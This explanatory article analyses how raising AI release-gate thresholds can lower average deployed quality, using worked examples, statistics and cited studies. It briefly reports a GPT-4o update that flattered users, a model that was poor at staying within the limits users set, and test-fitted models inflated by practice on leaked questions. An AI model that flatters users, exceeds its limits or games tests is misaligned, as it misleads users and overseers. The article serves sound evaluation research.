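# Can a stricter release threshold let worse AI models through? Selection and signalling when tests cover only some of the skills used in deployment

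## What does a release gate measure, and what does it miss?

A release gate is a rule that approves an AI model for deployment if its results on a fixed set of tests reach a set level. Developers need such rules because training seldom produces a single finished model. A training run produces many checkpoints (copies of the model from different moments in training), and a team whose product runs on a language model may build a new version every few days. Developers have to decide which of these candidates to release before anyone has seen them in use, so they rely on tests, which cover only some of the work that users will bring to the model.

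The threshold, written t, is the lowest score that passes, and a stricter gate has a higher t. If the candidates stay the same, a stricter gate never lets more models through. Whether the models that pass are better on average, as most people would expect, depends on how the tested skills relate to the untested ones.

### Guiding development and permitting release

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for an application that runs on a language model. Each build goes through automated tests on five dimensions, with a threshold on each; for safety, the build must pass at least 95% of the checks. The team based the thresholds on baselines from its own use of the system, and treats each as a trade-off between quality and speed of release. Two builds had severe failures, which showed up as a collapse in citations. The team found that the gate would have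 promoted both without the dimension that covers citations. Two builds are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how a gate can miss a severe failure when it lacks the relevant test.

The same benchmark can be used to guide a model's development or to decide whether to release it. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* calls the first use a compass and the second a certificate. A team building a model wants to know whether its last change helped, so it can tolerate scores that are uniformly too high or too low. Someone deciding whether the model is fit for use needs the absolute score to be meaningful, and the change since an earlier version hardly matters. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives an example from development. If a model drops 20 points on a general-knowledge benchmark after a change of training data, the drop matters to the builder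 and the absolute score hardly does.

A test that ranks models reliably can still be a poor basis for a pass mark. Koyejo's best evidence is a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A developer comparing two models would usually have made the same choice using the old test, but a gatekeeper with a fixed pass mark would have approved models that fell well short of it on new photographs.

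OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a similar pattern in the company's own models. Models with a strong habit of reasoning about how a test works respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This time the tests underestimated performance, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. Both results suggest that rankings can hold when scores shift, but neither guarantees it. The ImageNet experiment changed only the photographs and kept the task the same, whereas deployment also calls for skills that no version of the test includes, and models can rank differently on those skills.

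Mistakes in the two uses also harm different people. A developer that misreads a compass usually loses a training cycle, as Koyejo points out, but a wrongly issued certificate mostly hurts users, who had no part in the measurement.

One company may run both kinds of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) distinguishes "blocking" safety evaluations, which can stop a launch, from evaluations of hallucination and deception, which the company had until then used more to track progress than to stop one. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before it was released to the public, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

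### The score and the quality that users get

The gate uses the test score, S. Deployed quality, Q, is how well the model does the work the developer releases it to do. Untested skills, U, are skills that matter in deployment but are not part of the score. Skills here include behaviours such as asking permission before a risky step and declining to flatter.

S can differ from Q for two reasons. First, Q depends partly on U, and S may carry little information about U. Second, S can rise for reasons that don't benefit users, such as practice on leaked test questions. A test-fitted model is one whose high score comes from such sources. Researchers in educational testing call the first problem construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test covers only part of what it claims to measure. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that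 tests only factual recall.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows how a release gate can miss a flaw it doesn't test for. The update did well in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and general usefulness, which OpenAI describes as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. A small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days of launch, after finding it noticeably sycophantic.

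A higher pass mark on the same tests would probably not have helped, because the results were already so good. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also used these ratings as a measure in its trial with users. So the reward that probably made the model more sycophantic may also have improved its trial results, although OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem, and its account does not separate their effects.

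OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more capable at complex tasks in internal tests but worse at staying within the limits that users set. If OpenAI had tested only task completion, the model would have looked like an improvement.

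### Five models and one threshold

*Average passing quality*, A(t), is the mean deployed quality of the passing models, the candidates that score t or more:

A(t) = E[Q | S ≥ t]

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has five candidate models. Each model's score equals its tested skill exactly, and its deployed quality is the simple average of its tested and untested skill.

| Model | Tested skill (S) | Untested skill (U) | Deployed quality (Q) |
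|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 55 |

If the developer released all five, their average quality would be 64. A threshold of 55 removes E, and the average of the other four is (55 + 80 + 75 + 55) / 4 = 66.25. A threshold of 70 also removes D and raises the average to 70. But a threshold of 85 leaves only A, which has excellent test results but very poor untested skill, and the average drops to 55, lower than with no gate.

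A *reversal* is a range of thresholds over which raising the threshold lowers the average quality of the models that pass. In this example, it begins just above 75. At exactly 75, C is the marginal model, because its score equals the threshold and a slightly stricter gate would reject it. C has a quality of 75 and the passing models average 70, so rejecting C lowers the average, leaving A and B at 67.5. The general condition for a reversal builds on the fact that removing a better-than-average model lowers the average. Once the gate is strict enough to reject B as well, only A passes.

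The example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't measure how often one happens. The reversal here depends entirely on A, a model with top marks on the tests and almost no untested skill. If A's untested skill were 90, the average would rise with each increase in the threshold, reaching 90 at a threshold of 85.

### Three ways to judge a gate

"Does a stricter gate work better?" can mean at least three things: whether the average quality of passing models rises, whether the developer releases fewer bad models, and whether the developer rejects more good ones. The last two require a dividing line between good and bad models. If that line is at a quality of 60, B and C are good and the other three are bad.

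| Threshold | Passing models | Average passing quality | Bad models released | Good models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C, D, E | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| 55 | A, B, C, D | 66.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 70 | A, B, C | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 78 | A, B | 67.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 85 | A | 55 | 1 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 85 lowers the average of the released models by 15 points because it rejects the good models and leaves only A, the one bad model that had also passed at 70. For any fixed set of candidates, a stricter threshold can never add a bad release or admit a good model that a laxer one rejected, but it can move the average in either direction. A customer who has to pick blindly from the approved list cares about the average, but someone who fears a single disastrous release may reasonably prefer the stricter threshold even when it lowers the average, provided that it screens out some dangerous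 candidates.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) works through a larger case in which the three answers agree more closely. A team runs 12 benchmarks on each of 500 checkpoints, 10 of which it believes are acceptable. Pollanen assumes that a benchmark passes a flawed checkpoint 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time, and that the benchmarks are moderately correlated.

If the team requires 11 passes out of 12, a checkpoint that clears the gate has a 79.2% chance of being acceptable, the team should expect 2.3 false releases, and a good checkpoint has an 86% chance of clearing the gate. Requiring all 12 passes raises the chance that a cleared checkpoint is acceptable to 93.7% and cuts expected false releases to 0.4, but it lowers a good checkpoint's chance of clearing the gate to 62%. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in a real pipeline.

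Pollanen's model assumes that every test is a noisy indicator of one common criterion, so there is no separate skill for the tests to miss. If test results are also equally correlated among good and bad candidates, Pollanen proves that each extra required pass makes a cleared model more trustworthy, so a stricter gate does not let worse models through. A team that looked only at trustworthiness would then always require a pass on every test, however many good models it rejected. Pollanen therefore wants a gate judged on both the reliability of the models it clears and the share of good models it keeps.

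None of these measures shows what happens if the developer later picks one of the passing models. A(t) weights them equally, but a team that could somehow recognise B among A, B and C would have little reason to worry about the average.

### Tests that a model passes with a low score

Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, so a high score is a bad result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels that AI companies have set for such capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that reaches one of these levels needs extra safeguards, security or governance measures, though it may still be released. A model that stays below the level can go ahead without them. A stricter gate therefore has a lower cut-off, and "raising the threshold" would make it more lenient. The worry about what the test misses is also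 different, because a model may have a dangerous ability that the test failed to bring out. Whether stricter safety tests favour models that only look safe is a separate problem.

### What changes when the threshold changes

The table of thresholds above holds the five candidates fixed, but real developers may well respond to a new threshold. Three effects therefore need separate names. The *selection effect* is the change in the average quality of passing candidates that comes only from which candidates pass, with every candidate held fixed. The *training response* is the change in the candidates themselves when developers train them to meet the threshold. *Signalling* means inferring hidden quality from a developer's choice to bear the cost of passing.

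The five-model reversal is purely a selection effect. A stricter gate never adds a bad release if developers don't respond to it. Once they do, that guarantee no longer holds, because they may give a poor model that would have failed the old test enough practice to pass the new one.

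## When does a higher threshold raise the average quality of passing models?

In the five-model example, raising the threshold lowered the average quality of passing models because it rejected C, which was better than the average passing model. In other pools too, a higher threshold raises the average only if the models it newly rejects are worse, on average, than the models that passed the lower threshold.

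### The marginal model and the average

The comparison can be made exact for a large pool with a smooth spread of scores. Let m(t) = E[Q | S = t] be the average deployed quality of the marginal models, which score exactly t. Let f(t) be the density of scores at t, and P(t) the share of candidates that pass. Average passing quality is then

A(t) = (1 / P(t)) × ∫ m(s) f(s) ds, over all scores s from t upwards

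For each unit that the threshold rises, the integral shrinks by m(t)f(t) and the passing share shrinks by f(t). The quotient rule gives

A′(t) = [f(t) A(t) P(t) − m(t) f(t) P(t)] / P(t)² = h(t) [A(t) − m(t)]

where h(t) = f(t) / P(t), the density of scores at the threshold divided by the share of candidates passing. Since h(t) is never negative, the sign depends entirely on the bracket. A stricter gate lowers the average exactly when the marginal model is better than the average passing model. The factor h(t) only sets the speed: the average moves quickly where many of the passing models sit right at the threshold, and hardly at all where few do.

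Raising the threshold can lower the average quality of passing models even if the model it newly rejects is worse than most of the pool. This happens when the models that still pass are, on average, worse than the rejected one.

The economists Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, use the same condition for a jump between two thresholds. Raising the threshold lowers the average if the candidates who score between the two are better on average than those who score above the higher one. In their example, a journal editor receives papers of which 10% deserve an A−, 40% a B+, 40% a B− and 10% a C+. Referees grade a paper correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise err by two grades, up or down with equal chance. An editor who accepts only papers graded A or better takes 5% of submissions, and four in five of those are B+ papers that were graded too high. If she also accepts papers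 graded A−, she takes 13% of submissions. The added papers are all true A− papers, so the share of A− papers rises from one in five to nine in thirteen.

Lagziel and Lehrer also prove two limits on when and how much a higher threshold can lower the average quality of passing models. Both apply when the test and deployed quality share a scale, so that the test's error is S − Q. First, raising the threshold can never lower the average by more than the gap between the largest and smallest possible errors. Second, raising the threshold cannot lower the average at all while the threshold stays low enough. For example, if the test never understates a model's quality by more than 10 points, this holds for thresholds up to 10 points below the pool's average quality, because they reject only models of below-average quality.

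### Normally distributed scores and quality

The calculation is simplest when Q and S follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Let r be the correlation between Q and S across the whole pool, and z the threshold measured in standard deviations (SD) above the mean score. Then

A(t) = mean of Q + r × (SD of Q) × λ(z)

Here λ(z) is the inverse Mills ratio, which is the height of the standard normal curve at z divided by the area to the right of z. It equals the average standardised score of the passing models, which is about 0.80 when the threshold is at the mean, 1.53 when it is 1 SD above the mean and 2.37 when it is 2 SD above. The table shows results for one positive and one negative correlation, with quality measured in SD from the pool's mean.

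| Threshold z | Share passing | Average passing quality, r = 0.5 | Marginal model, r = 0.5 | Average passing quality, r = −0.2 | Marginal model, r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.76 | 0.50 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.19 | 1.00 | −0.47 | −0.40 |

With the positive correlation, the marginal model is always worse than the average passing model, so each increase in the threshold helps. With the negative one it is always better, and each increase hurts. This follows from the general condition. Under normality the marginal model's expected quality is the mean of Q plus r × (SD of Q) × z, so

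A(t) − m(t) = r × (SD of Q) × [λ(z) − z]

The average of all scores above z must exceed z, so the last bracket is always positive, and the sign of r alone determines whether a higher threshold raises or lowers average quality. A weak positive correlation makes a strict gate less useful but never harmful. The average also cannot rise up to some intermediate threshold and then fall beyond it. The sign of r depends on how the tested and untested skills are related, which matters most when several gates test different tasks.

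Estimating r is hard in practice because a developer usually sees deployed quality only for the models it released. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated the equivalent problem in graduate admissions. He generated students whose performance depended on two traits plus chance, admitted the top 23%, and measured how well each trait predicted performance among those admitted. The correlations were weaker than in the full applicant pool, and under some admissions rules they were negative. Applicants with a low score on one trait had got in because they were strong on the other.

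With a single normally distributed score, the correlation among passing models has the same sign as the correlation among all candidates but is weaker. A correlation of 0.5 across all candidates shrinks to about 0.25 among those that pass a threshold 1 SD above the mean. A developer that put the smaller figure into the formula would underestimate how much its threshold was helping.

### Conditions that rule out a reversal

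Without normality, the correlation is a much less reliable guide to whether a higher threshold raises average quality. Across the five invented models, score and quality have a correlation of 0.38, yet raising the threshold lowers the average quality of the passing models from 70 to 55.

A negative correlation is more informative, because it guarantees that some increase in the threshold lowers the average quality of passing models, whatever the shape of the distribution. The covariance of S and Q equals P(t) × [A(t) − mean of Q], integrated over all thresholds. If the covariance is negative, the passing models must be worse on average than the whole pool at some threshold. With no threshold, every model passes and the two averages are equal, so raising the threshold to that level lowers the average.

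Ruling out a reversal therefore requires a stronger condition than a positive correlation, and that condition must restrict how scores are generated, not just the candidates' quality. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded distribution of quality, there is an unbiased error, independent of quality, that produces a reversal.

The simplest sufficient condition is that m(t) never falls as t rises, so that models with higher scores are at least as good on average. Passing models are then at least as good on average as those scoring exactly at the threshold. This condition is stronger than necessary because it rules out any dip in average quality as scores rise. Esary and Proschan (1967) use small examples to show this in *Relationships Among Some Notions of Bivariate Dependence*. In the table below, a quarter of the candidates get each of four scores and every model is either good or bad,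 so average quality is the share that are good.

| Score | Good at this score, pool 1 | Good at this score or above, pool 1 | Good at this score, pool 2 | Good at this score or above, pool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

In both pools, average quality dips at a score of 3. In the first, the top scorers are good enough to offset the dip, so raising the threshold never lowers the average quality of passing models. In the second, they aren't, and raising the threshold from 2 to 3 lowers that average.

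The first pool satisfies a condition called *right tail increasing* dependence, which requires that, for every level of quality q, the share of passing models better than q never falls as the threshold rises. A stricter threshold therefore never lowers the average quality of passing models, nor the share that are good, wherever a gatekeeper draws the line between good and bad. The condition can hold even if m(t) dips locally. *Relationships Among Some Concepts of Bivariate Dependence* (Esary and Proschan, 1972) proves that the condition implies a non-negative covariance between score and quality, so a pool in which the two are negatively correlated cannot meet it.

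Right tail increasing dependence almost restates the conclusion, and a gatekeeper would need to know the quality of the passing models to check it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) instead gives a condition on the test, the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. For any two levels of quality, the share of models at the higher level that get a particular score, divided by the share at the lower level that get it, must rise with the score.

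Milgrom proves that the strict form of this property holds exactly when a higher score is better news about quality, whatever the mix of quality levels in the pool. He extends the result to ranges of scores. Passing a threshold t means scoring anywhere from t to the top of the scale, so passing a stricter threshold is also better news.

A test lacks this property if its highest scores come disproportionately from worse models. Suppose that 5% of excellent models and 20% of mediocre ones score 99 or more, because some developers of mediocre models trained on leaked questions, while scores around 90 come mostly from excellent models. The ratio then drops at the top. Milgrom's guarantee covers every possible mix of excellent and mediocre models, but only if the distribution of scores within each kind stays the same. If more developers start to train on leaked questions, a test that had the property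 can lose it even though its questions haven't changed.

The last condition applies when the score is a sum of separate parts, and comes from a theorem Bradley Efron proved in 1965. *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) restates and extends it. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, which gives it a single peak and tails no heavier than those of an exponential distribution. If S = X + Y, where X and Y are independent and have log-concave densities, then the expected value, given S, of any quantity that never falls when X or Y rises also never falls as S rises. The theorem holds for any number of independent log-concave parts, according to Saumard and Wellner's 2014 review, *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity*.

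For a release gate, X could be the tested skill and Y the amount by which practice on the test inflates the score. If average quality never falls as either rises, m(t) never falls and there is no reversal. This condition allows practice that raises the score without changing quality, so test-fitted models are not enough by themselves to cause a reversal, but it rules out practice that reduces untested skills. The theorem also does not cover scores with heavy tails or pools that mix two distinct kinds of model, which are the most natural ways for a reversal to occur even though higher scores usually mean better models.

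Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI models, since one training decision can affect several skills. Saumard and Wellner show that some dependent pairs also have Efron's property. Two normally distributed parts have it if neither has a negative covariance with the total score.

If quality is exactly X and Y is only measurement error, the requirement on X disappears. Oudghiri (2020), in *Generalizations of Efron's theorem*, notes that the log-concave densities are precisely those that satisfy

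f(a₁ − b₁) f(a₂ − b₂) ≥ f(a₁ − b₂) f(a₂ − b₁) whenever a₁ ≤ a₂ and b₁ ≤ b₂

If the a's are scores and the b's are levels of quality, this is the monotone likelihood ratio property for a test whose score is quality plus error. Log-concave error therefore rules out a reversal, whatever the distribution of quality in the pool. This guarantee doesn't hold for errors with thicker tails than an exponential. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) shows that with such errors and an upper limit on quality, a high enough score can indicate lower quality than a lower score does.

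### A model of college admissions

*The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (Bentley, Sen and Ziani, 2026) studies a selection problem very similar to this one. Each applicant has an academic ability and a "soft skill" such as communication. The university sees only one noisy score, which gives academic ability a weight of α and the soft skill a weight of 1 − α. The university itself values the two with different weights, β and 1 − β. The score may therefore put most of its weight on the skill the university values less.

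The average quality of admitted students nevertheless rises with the threshold. Bentley and colleagues derive it as

average quality = [αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)] / σ × λ(threshold / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score, including its noise. This is the normal formula again, with the first factor in place of r × (SD of Q).

The correlation between score and quality stays positive even under extreme misalignment. If the test gives academic ability 90% of the weight, the university gives it 10%, and the score has no noise, the correlation is about 0.22. Students who pass a threshold 1 SD above the mean are then, on average, about a third of an SD better than the average applicant.

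Three assumptions produce this result. The two skills and the noise are normally distributed, so only the sign of r, the correlation between score and quality, matters. Both skills have positive weights in both the score and the university's idea of quality, so neither counts against an applicant. And the skills are independent, so selecting for one doesn't select against the other. The result depends heavily on this third assumption. In the extreme example, a correlation between the two skills below about −0.22 would make r negative, so raising the threshold would always lower the average quality of the students admitted. The admissions model gives good reason not to worry about a test merely because it is incomplete, but it provides no evidence that AI models' tested and untested skills are unrelated.

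The result still holds when Bentley and colleagues add a second university and let applicants with two offers choose at random, with a bias towards the more selective one. A university whose threshold is just below its rival's can increase both the quality and the number of its students by raising its threshold just above the rival's. That gain comes from applicants changing where they go, so it isn't purely a selection effect.

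### A stricter gate and a less noisy one

A team that distrusts its gate can raise the threshold or make the test more accurate, for instance by asking more questions. These changes can move the average quality of passing models in opposite directions. According to *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026), reducing the assessment error can lower the average quality of those selected if the threshold stays fixed, but never does if the gatekeeper adjusts the threshold so that the same share of candidates passes.

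Suppose quality is normally distributed with an SD of 1. One test measures it perfectly, and another adds an independent normal error, also with an SD of 1.

| Fixed threshold | Share passing, perfect test | Average, perfect test | Share passing, noisy test | Average, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 SD below mean quality | 93% | 0.14 | 86% | 0.19 |
| 1 SD above mean quality | 16% | 1.53 | 24% | 0.92 |

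At the strict gate, noise lowers the average quality of passing models, as one would expect. At the lenient gate, the noisy test gives a higher average even though it makes more mistakes, because it wrongly rejects many models just above the threshold, which are worse than the average passing model. For independent normal errors, Lu and Smits calculate that adding a little noise to a perfect test raises the average only if more than about 80% of candidates would have passed without it. The effect also depends on the distribution of the added noise. In *Screening Dominance*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) find that extra noise with just two possible values can sometimes improve a selection.

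Bentley and colleagues instead hold constant the expected quality of a university's marginal applicant. To maintain that quality as the score gets noisier, the university raises its threshold. It then admits fewer students, and their average quality falls.

The reassuring half of Lu and Smits's result may not apply when a test omits skills. They define error as the whole difference between the assessment and true value, so shrinking it also closes the gap left by untested skills, whereas running the same test more times reduces only the random part. Suppose the tested skill has a correlation of −0.3 with deployed quality, and random error in the test weakens the correlation between score and quality to −0.2. Under normality, passing the top 16% selects models whose average quality is 0.31 SD below the pool's. If the team removes all the random error and still passes 16%, that average falls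 to 0.46 SD below the pool's.

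## How can a higher threshold lower the average when better scores usually mean better models?

A higher threshold can lower the average quality of released models even when score and quality are positively correlated across the pool. Only the top scorers pass a strict threshold, and a small group of poor models with very high scores can be enough to bring down the average among them.

### A small group of test-fitted models

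In another invented example, 900 of 1,000 candidates are generalists, whose deployed quality equals their score. Their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and an SD of 10. The other 100 are test-fitted. Their scores have a mean of 75 and the same SD, but each has a deployed quality of only 30.

Score and quality are still positively correlated across the pool. The generalists contribute 0.9 × 100 = 90 to the covariance. The test-fitted models score 15 points higher than the generalists, but their quality is on average 30 points lower, which subtracts 0.9 × 0.1 × 15 × 30 = 40.5. Dividing the remaining 49.5 by the product of the SDs of score and quality (about 11.0 and 13.1) gives a correlation of about 0.35.

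To find the average quality of the passing models, work out how many of each group pass. A threshold of 80 is 2 SD above the generalists' mean, so 2.28% of them pass, or about 20.5 models, with an average quality of 60 + 10 × 2.37 = 83.7. The same threshold is only half an SD above the test-fitted mean, so 30.9 of those models pass. The average is therefore

A(80) = (20.5 × 83.7 + 30.9 × 30) / (20.5 + 30.9) = 51.4

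| Threshold | Generalists passing | Their average quality | Test-fitted models passing | Test-fitted share | Average passing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 450 | 68.0 | 93 | 17% | 61.5 |
| 65 | 278 | 71.4 | 84 | 23% | 61.8 |
| 70 | 143 | 75.3 | 69 | 33% | 60.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 83.7 | 31 | 60% | 51.4 |
| 90 | 1 | 92.8 | 7 | 85% | 39.7 |

With no gate at all the average would be 57, so a threshold of 80 is worse than releasing everything. The generalists that pass get steadily better, but they run out much faster than the test-fitted models do. At a score of s, the number of test-fitted models per generalist is

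(1/9) × e^(0.15 × (s − 67.5))

Each extra 10 points multiplies the ratio of test-fitted models to generalists by about 4.5. Generalists outnumber test-fitted models nine to one at a score of 67.5, but the two are equally common at about 82.

The average quality of the models that pass is highest when the threshold is just under 64, which about 40% of the pool meets. But a model's expected quality keeps rising with its score until about 71, and more than four-fifths of the candidates score below that. So between 64 and 71, raising the threshold lowers the average even though the newly rejected models are, on average, worse than those scoring just above them.

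### Fewer bad releases, but a larger share of them

Raising the threshold from 60 to 90 cuts the number of test-fitted models released from about 93 to 7, but raises their share of all releases from 17% to 85%. Which figure matters depends on how users reach the models. If every approved model brings its own users, the stricter threshold protects most of the people whom test-fitted models would have harmed. If customers instead pick at random from the approved list, it makes them five times as likely to get a test-fitted model.

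A threshold of 90 also excludes many good models, since it rejects nearly all of the 450 generalists that pass at 60. These figures are expected numbers, and at 90 the actual counts depend heavily on chance. In about three pools out of ten, no generalist would pass.

The arithmetic is sound, but real pools of models may not look like this. The example depends on test-fitted models becoming relatively more common as scores rise. If their scores had the same distribution as the generalists', they would make up 10% of the passing models at every threshold, and a stricter threshold would always raise the average.

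The reversal also depends on the number of test-fitted models. With 10 of them in the 1,000 instead of 100, it begins only at a threshold of about 81, where the gate passes about 2% of candidates. A developer that approves one candidate in ten would never reach that threshold. Making the test-fitted models better has a similar but weaker effect. If their quality were 60, the average would peak at 70.6 with a threshold near 74 and drop only to 65 at a threshold of 90.

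Real candidates may also not fall into two groups, since models can have more or less practice on the test. Efron's theorem could then rule out a reversal, provided that the boost from practice had light tails and was unrelated to quality. There is therefore a good case against assuming a reversal.

### Rare but enormous errors

In the mixed pool, the models with inflated scores are also the poor ones. Even without this link, a higher threshold can lower average quality if scores occasionally contain a very large error. Let the score be S = Q + X, where Q is quality and the error X is independent of Q. Score and quality are then positively correlated whenever quality varies.

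Independence between test error and quality also limits how far a stricter threshold can lower the average. Among models with a given error x, those with quality of at least t − x pass, and a minimum on quality can't lower the average. The passing models are therefore at least as good on average as the whole pool. A stricter threshold can lose the gains from a laxer one, but unlike in the mixed pool, it can't do worse than having no threshold.

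It can waste all of the gain, however. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when someone optimises an imperfect measure of what they want. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Most of the paper concerns training language models on a learned reward, but one theorem covers a plain threshold. It makes these assumptions:

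- Quality and error are independent, and average quality is finite.
- The error is *subexponential*. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- High quality is much rarer than a large error of the same size. For some p > 1, t^p × P(Q > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

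Under these assumptions, the average quality of passing models returns to the average of the unselected pool as the threshold rises without limit.

An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Subexponential is a slightly stricter condition. Normal errors have much thinner tails, and fewer than 1% of those above 4 SD also exceed 5 SD. If the chance of an error above x is instead proportional to x^(−2.5), 57% of the errors above 4 units also exceed 5.

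The proof starts from the average that the gate produces, in which f(q) is the density of quality in the pool:

E[Q | S ≥ t] = ∫ q f(q) P(X > t − q) dq / ∫ f(q) P(X > t − q) dq

Kwa and colleagues split the range of possible qualities at −h(t) and h(t), where h(t) grows slowly with the threshold t. Nearly all candidates fall between these two values. The tail of X is so flat far out that P(X > t − q) is almost the same for all of them, so better and worse models pass the gate at nearly the same rate and their mix hardly changes.

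The rest of the proof shows that no other candidates matter in the limit. Models with quality below −h(t) are rare and need an even larger error to pass. For a model with quality between h(t) and t − h(t) to pass, fairly high quality must coincide with a fairly large error, which is much less likely than one huge error. A model with quality above t − h(t) could pass almost on quality alone, but the third assumption makes such models vanishingly rare compared with those that pass on a huge error.

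### How strict is too strict?

A theorem about the limit doesn't establish whether a realistic gate would ever reach it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines specific distributions, also with independent errors. In one case, quality is spread evenly over a range and the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum and β greater than 3. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the models that pass first increases, then falls back to the pool's average.

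Suppose, for example, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the chance of an error above x points is (10/x)^2.5 for any x of 10 or more, a power law with β = 3.5. Every score is then at least 10 points too high, and the average error is about 17. The correlation between score and quality is 0.89, which most people would consider excellent.

| Threshold | Share passing | Average passing quality |
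|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 50 |
| 80 | 36% | 80.6 |
| 100 | 16% | 88.7 |
| 106 | 10% | 89.7 |
| 120 | 2.2% | 81.9 |
| 150 | 0.5% | 71.5 |
| 200 | 0.14% | 64.1 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the fall through the amount by which passing models clear the threshold. With a power law, the further an error has to reach, the more it tends to overshoot. Once the threshold is high enough that every model needs more than the minimum error, passing models of quality q have an average score of

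t + (t − q) / (β − 2)

In this example, when the threshold is 120, passing models of quality 90 have an average score of 140, while passing models of quality 30 average 180. Raising the threshold further therefore tends to remove the better models first.

They also suggest a rough rule for such cases, which is to be wary of selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and quality in the whole pool. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about half the candidates, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule looks too cautious for the pool in the table, where the limit is about 52% but the average keeps rising until only about 10% pass.

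Other distributions give different results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when errors are exponentially distributed and quality is evenly spread, the average rises to a plateau as the threshold increases. If quality and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. Very high scores remain an excellent guide to quality when exceptional models are more common than exceptional errors.

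The results for log-normal errors are only numerical. In them, the average rises, falls and then rises again as the threshold increases. The second rise cannot last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and so, by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, the average must eventually return to the average of the whole pool.

If a developer with 50 candidates approved only the one or two highest-scoring, the approved models would average about 82 even in this heavy-tailed pool, well above the average of 50 with no gate. The severe losses occur only in pools of many hundreds or thousands. A developer might have that many candidates if it counted every checkpoint, but not if it counted only serious candidates for release.

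Many test scores are also percentages, so their errors are bounded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded error is never strictly heavy-tailed, but they count it as effectively heavy-tailed if it gets large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Their own measurements mostly support the sceptic's view. They examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The rewards for 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the results were ambiguous for one reward model and again looked normal for the other. But these measurements show how rewards vary across pieces of text, so they are only weak evidence of how a benchmark's errors vary across candidate models.

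### Errors that depend on quality

The assumption that a score's error is independent of the model's true quality is harder to defend. A percentage score can overstate a model whose true score is 95 by at most 5 points, but it can overstate one whose true score is 30 by as many as 70. The ceiling of 100 therefore rules out unlimited errors but leaves room for larger ones in worse models.

When errors depend on quality, a higher threshold can lower average quality even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a pool of models whose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The test is exact for models more than 1 SD from the mean. For the rest, it adds a normal error with a mean of 0 and an SD of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and the correlation between score and quality is about 0.52.

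| Threshold | Share passing | Average passing quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

The average falls by more than half while the gate still passes one candidate in twenty. Few models are truly 3 SD above the mean, so most that score that high are mediocre models with lucky errors. In the limit, the average climbs towards 1, not back to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among models with noisy scores, those closest to 1 need the least luck to pass. That recovery happens at thresholds far too high to help a gatekeeper choosing among the thresholds considered here.

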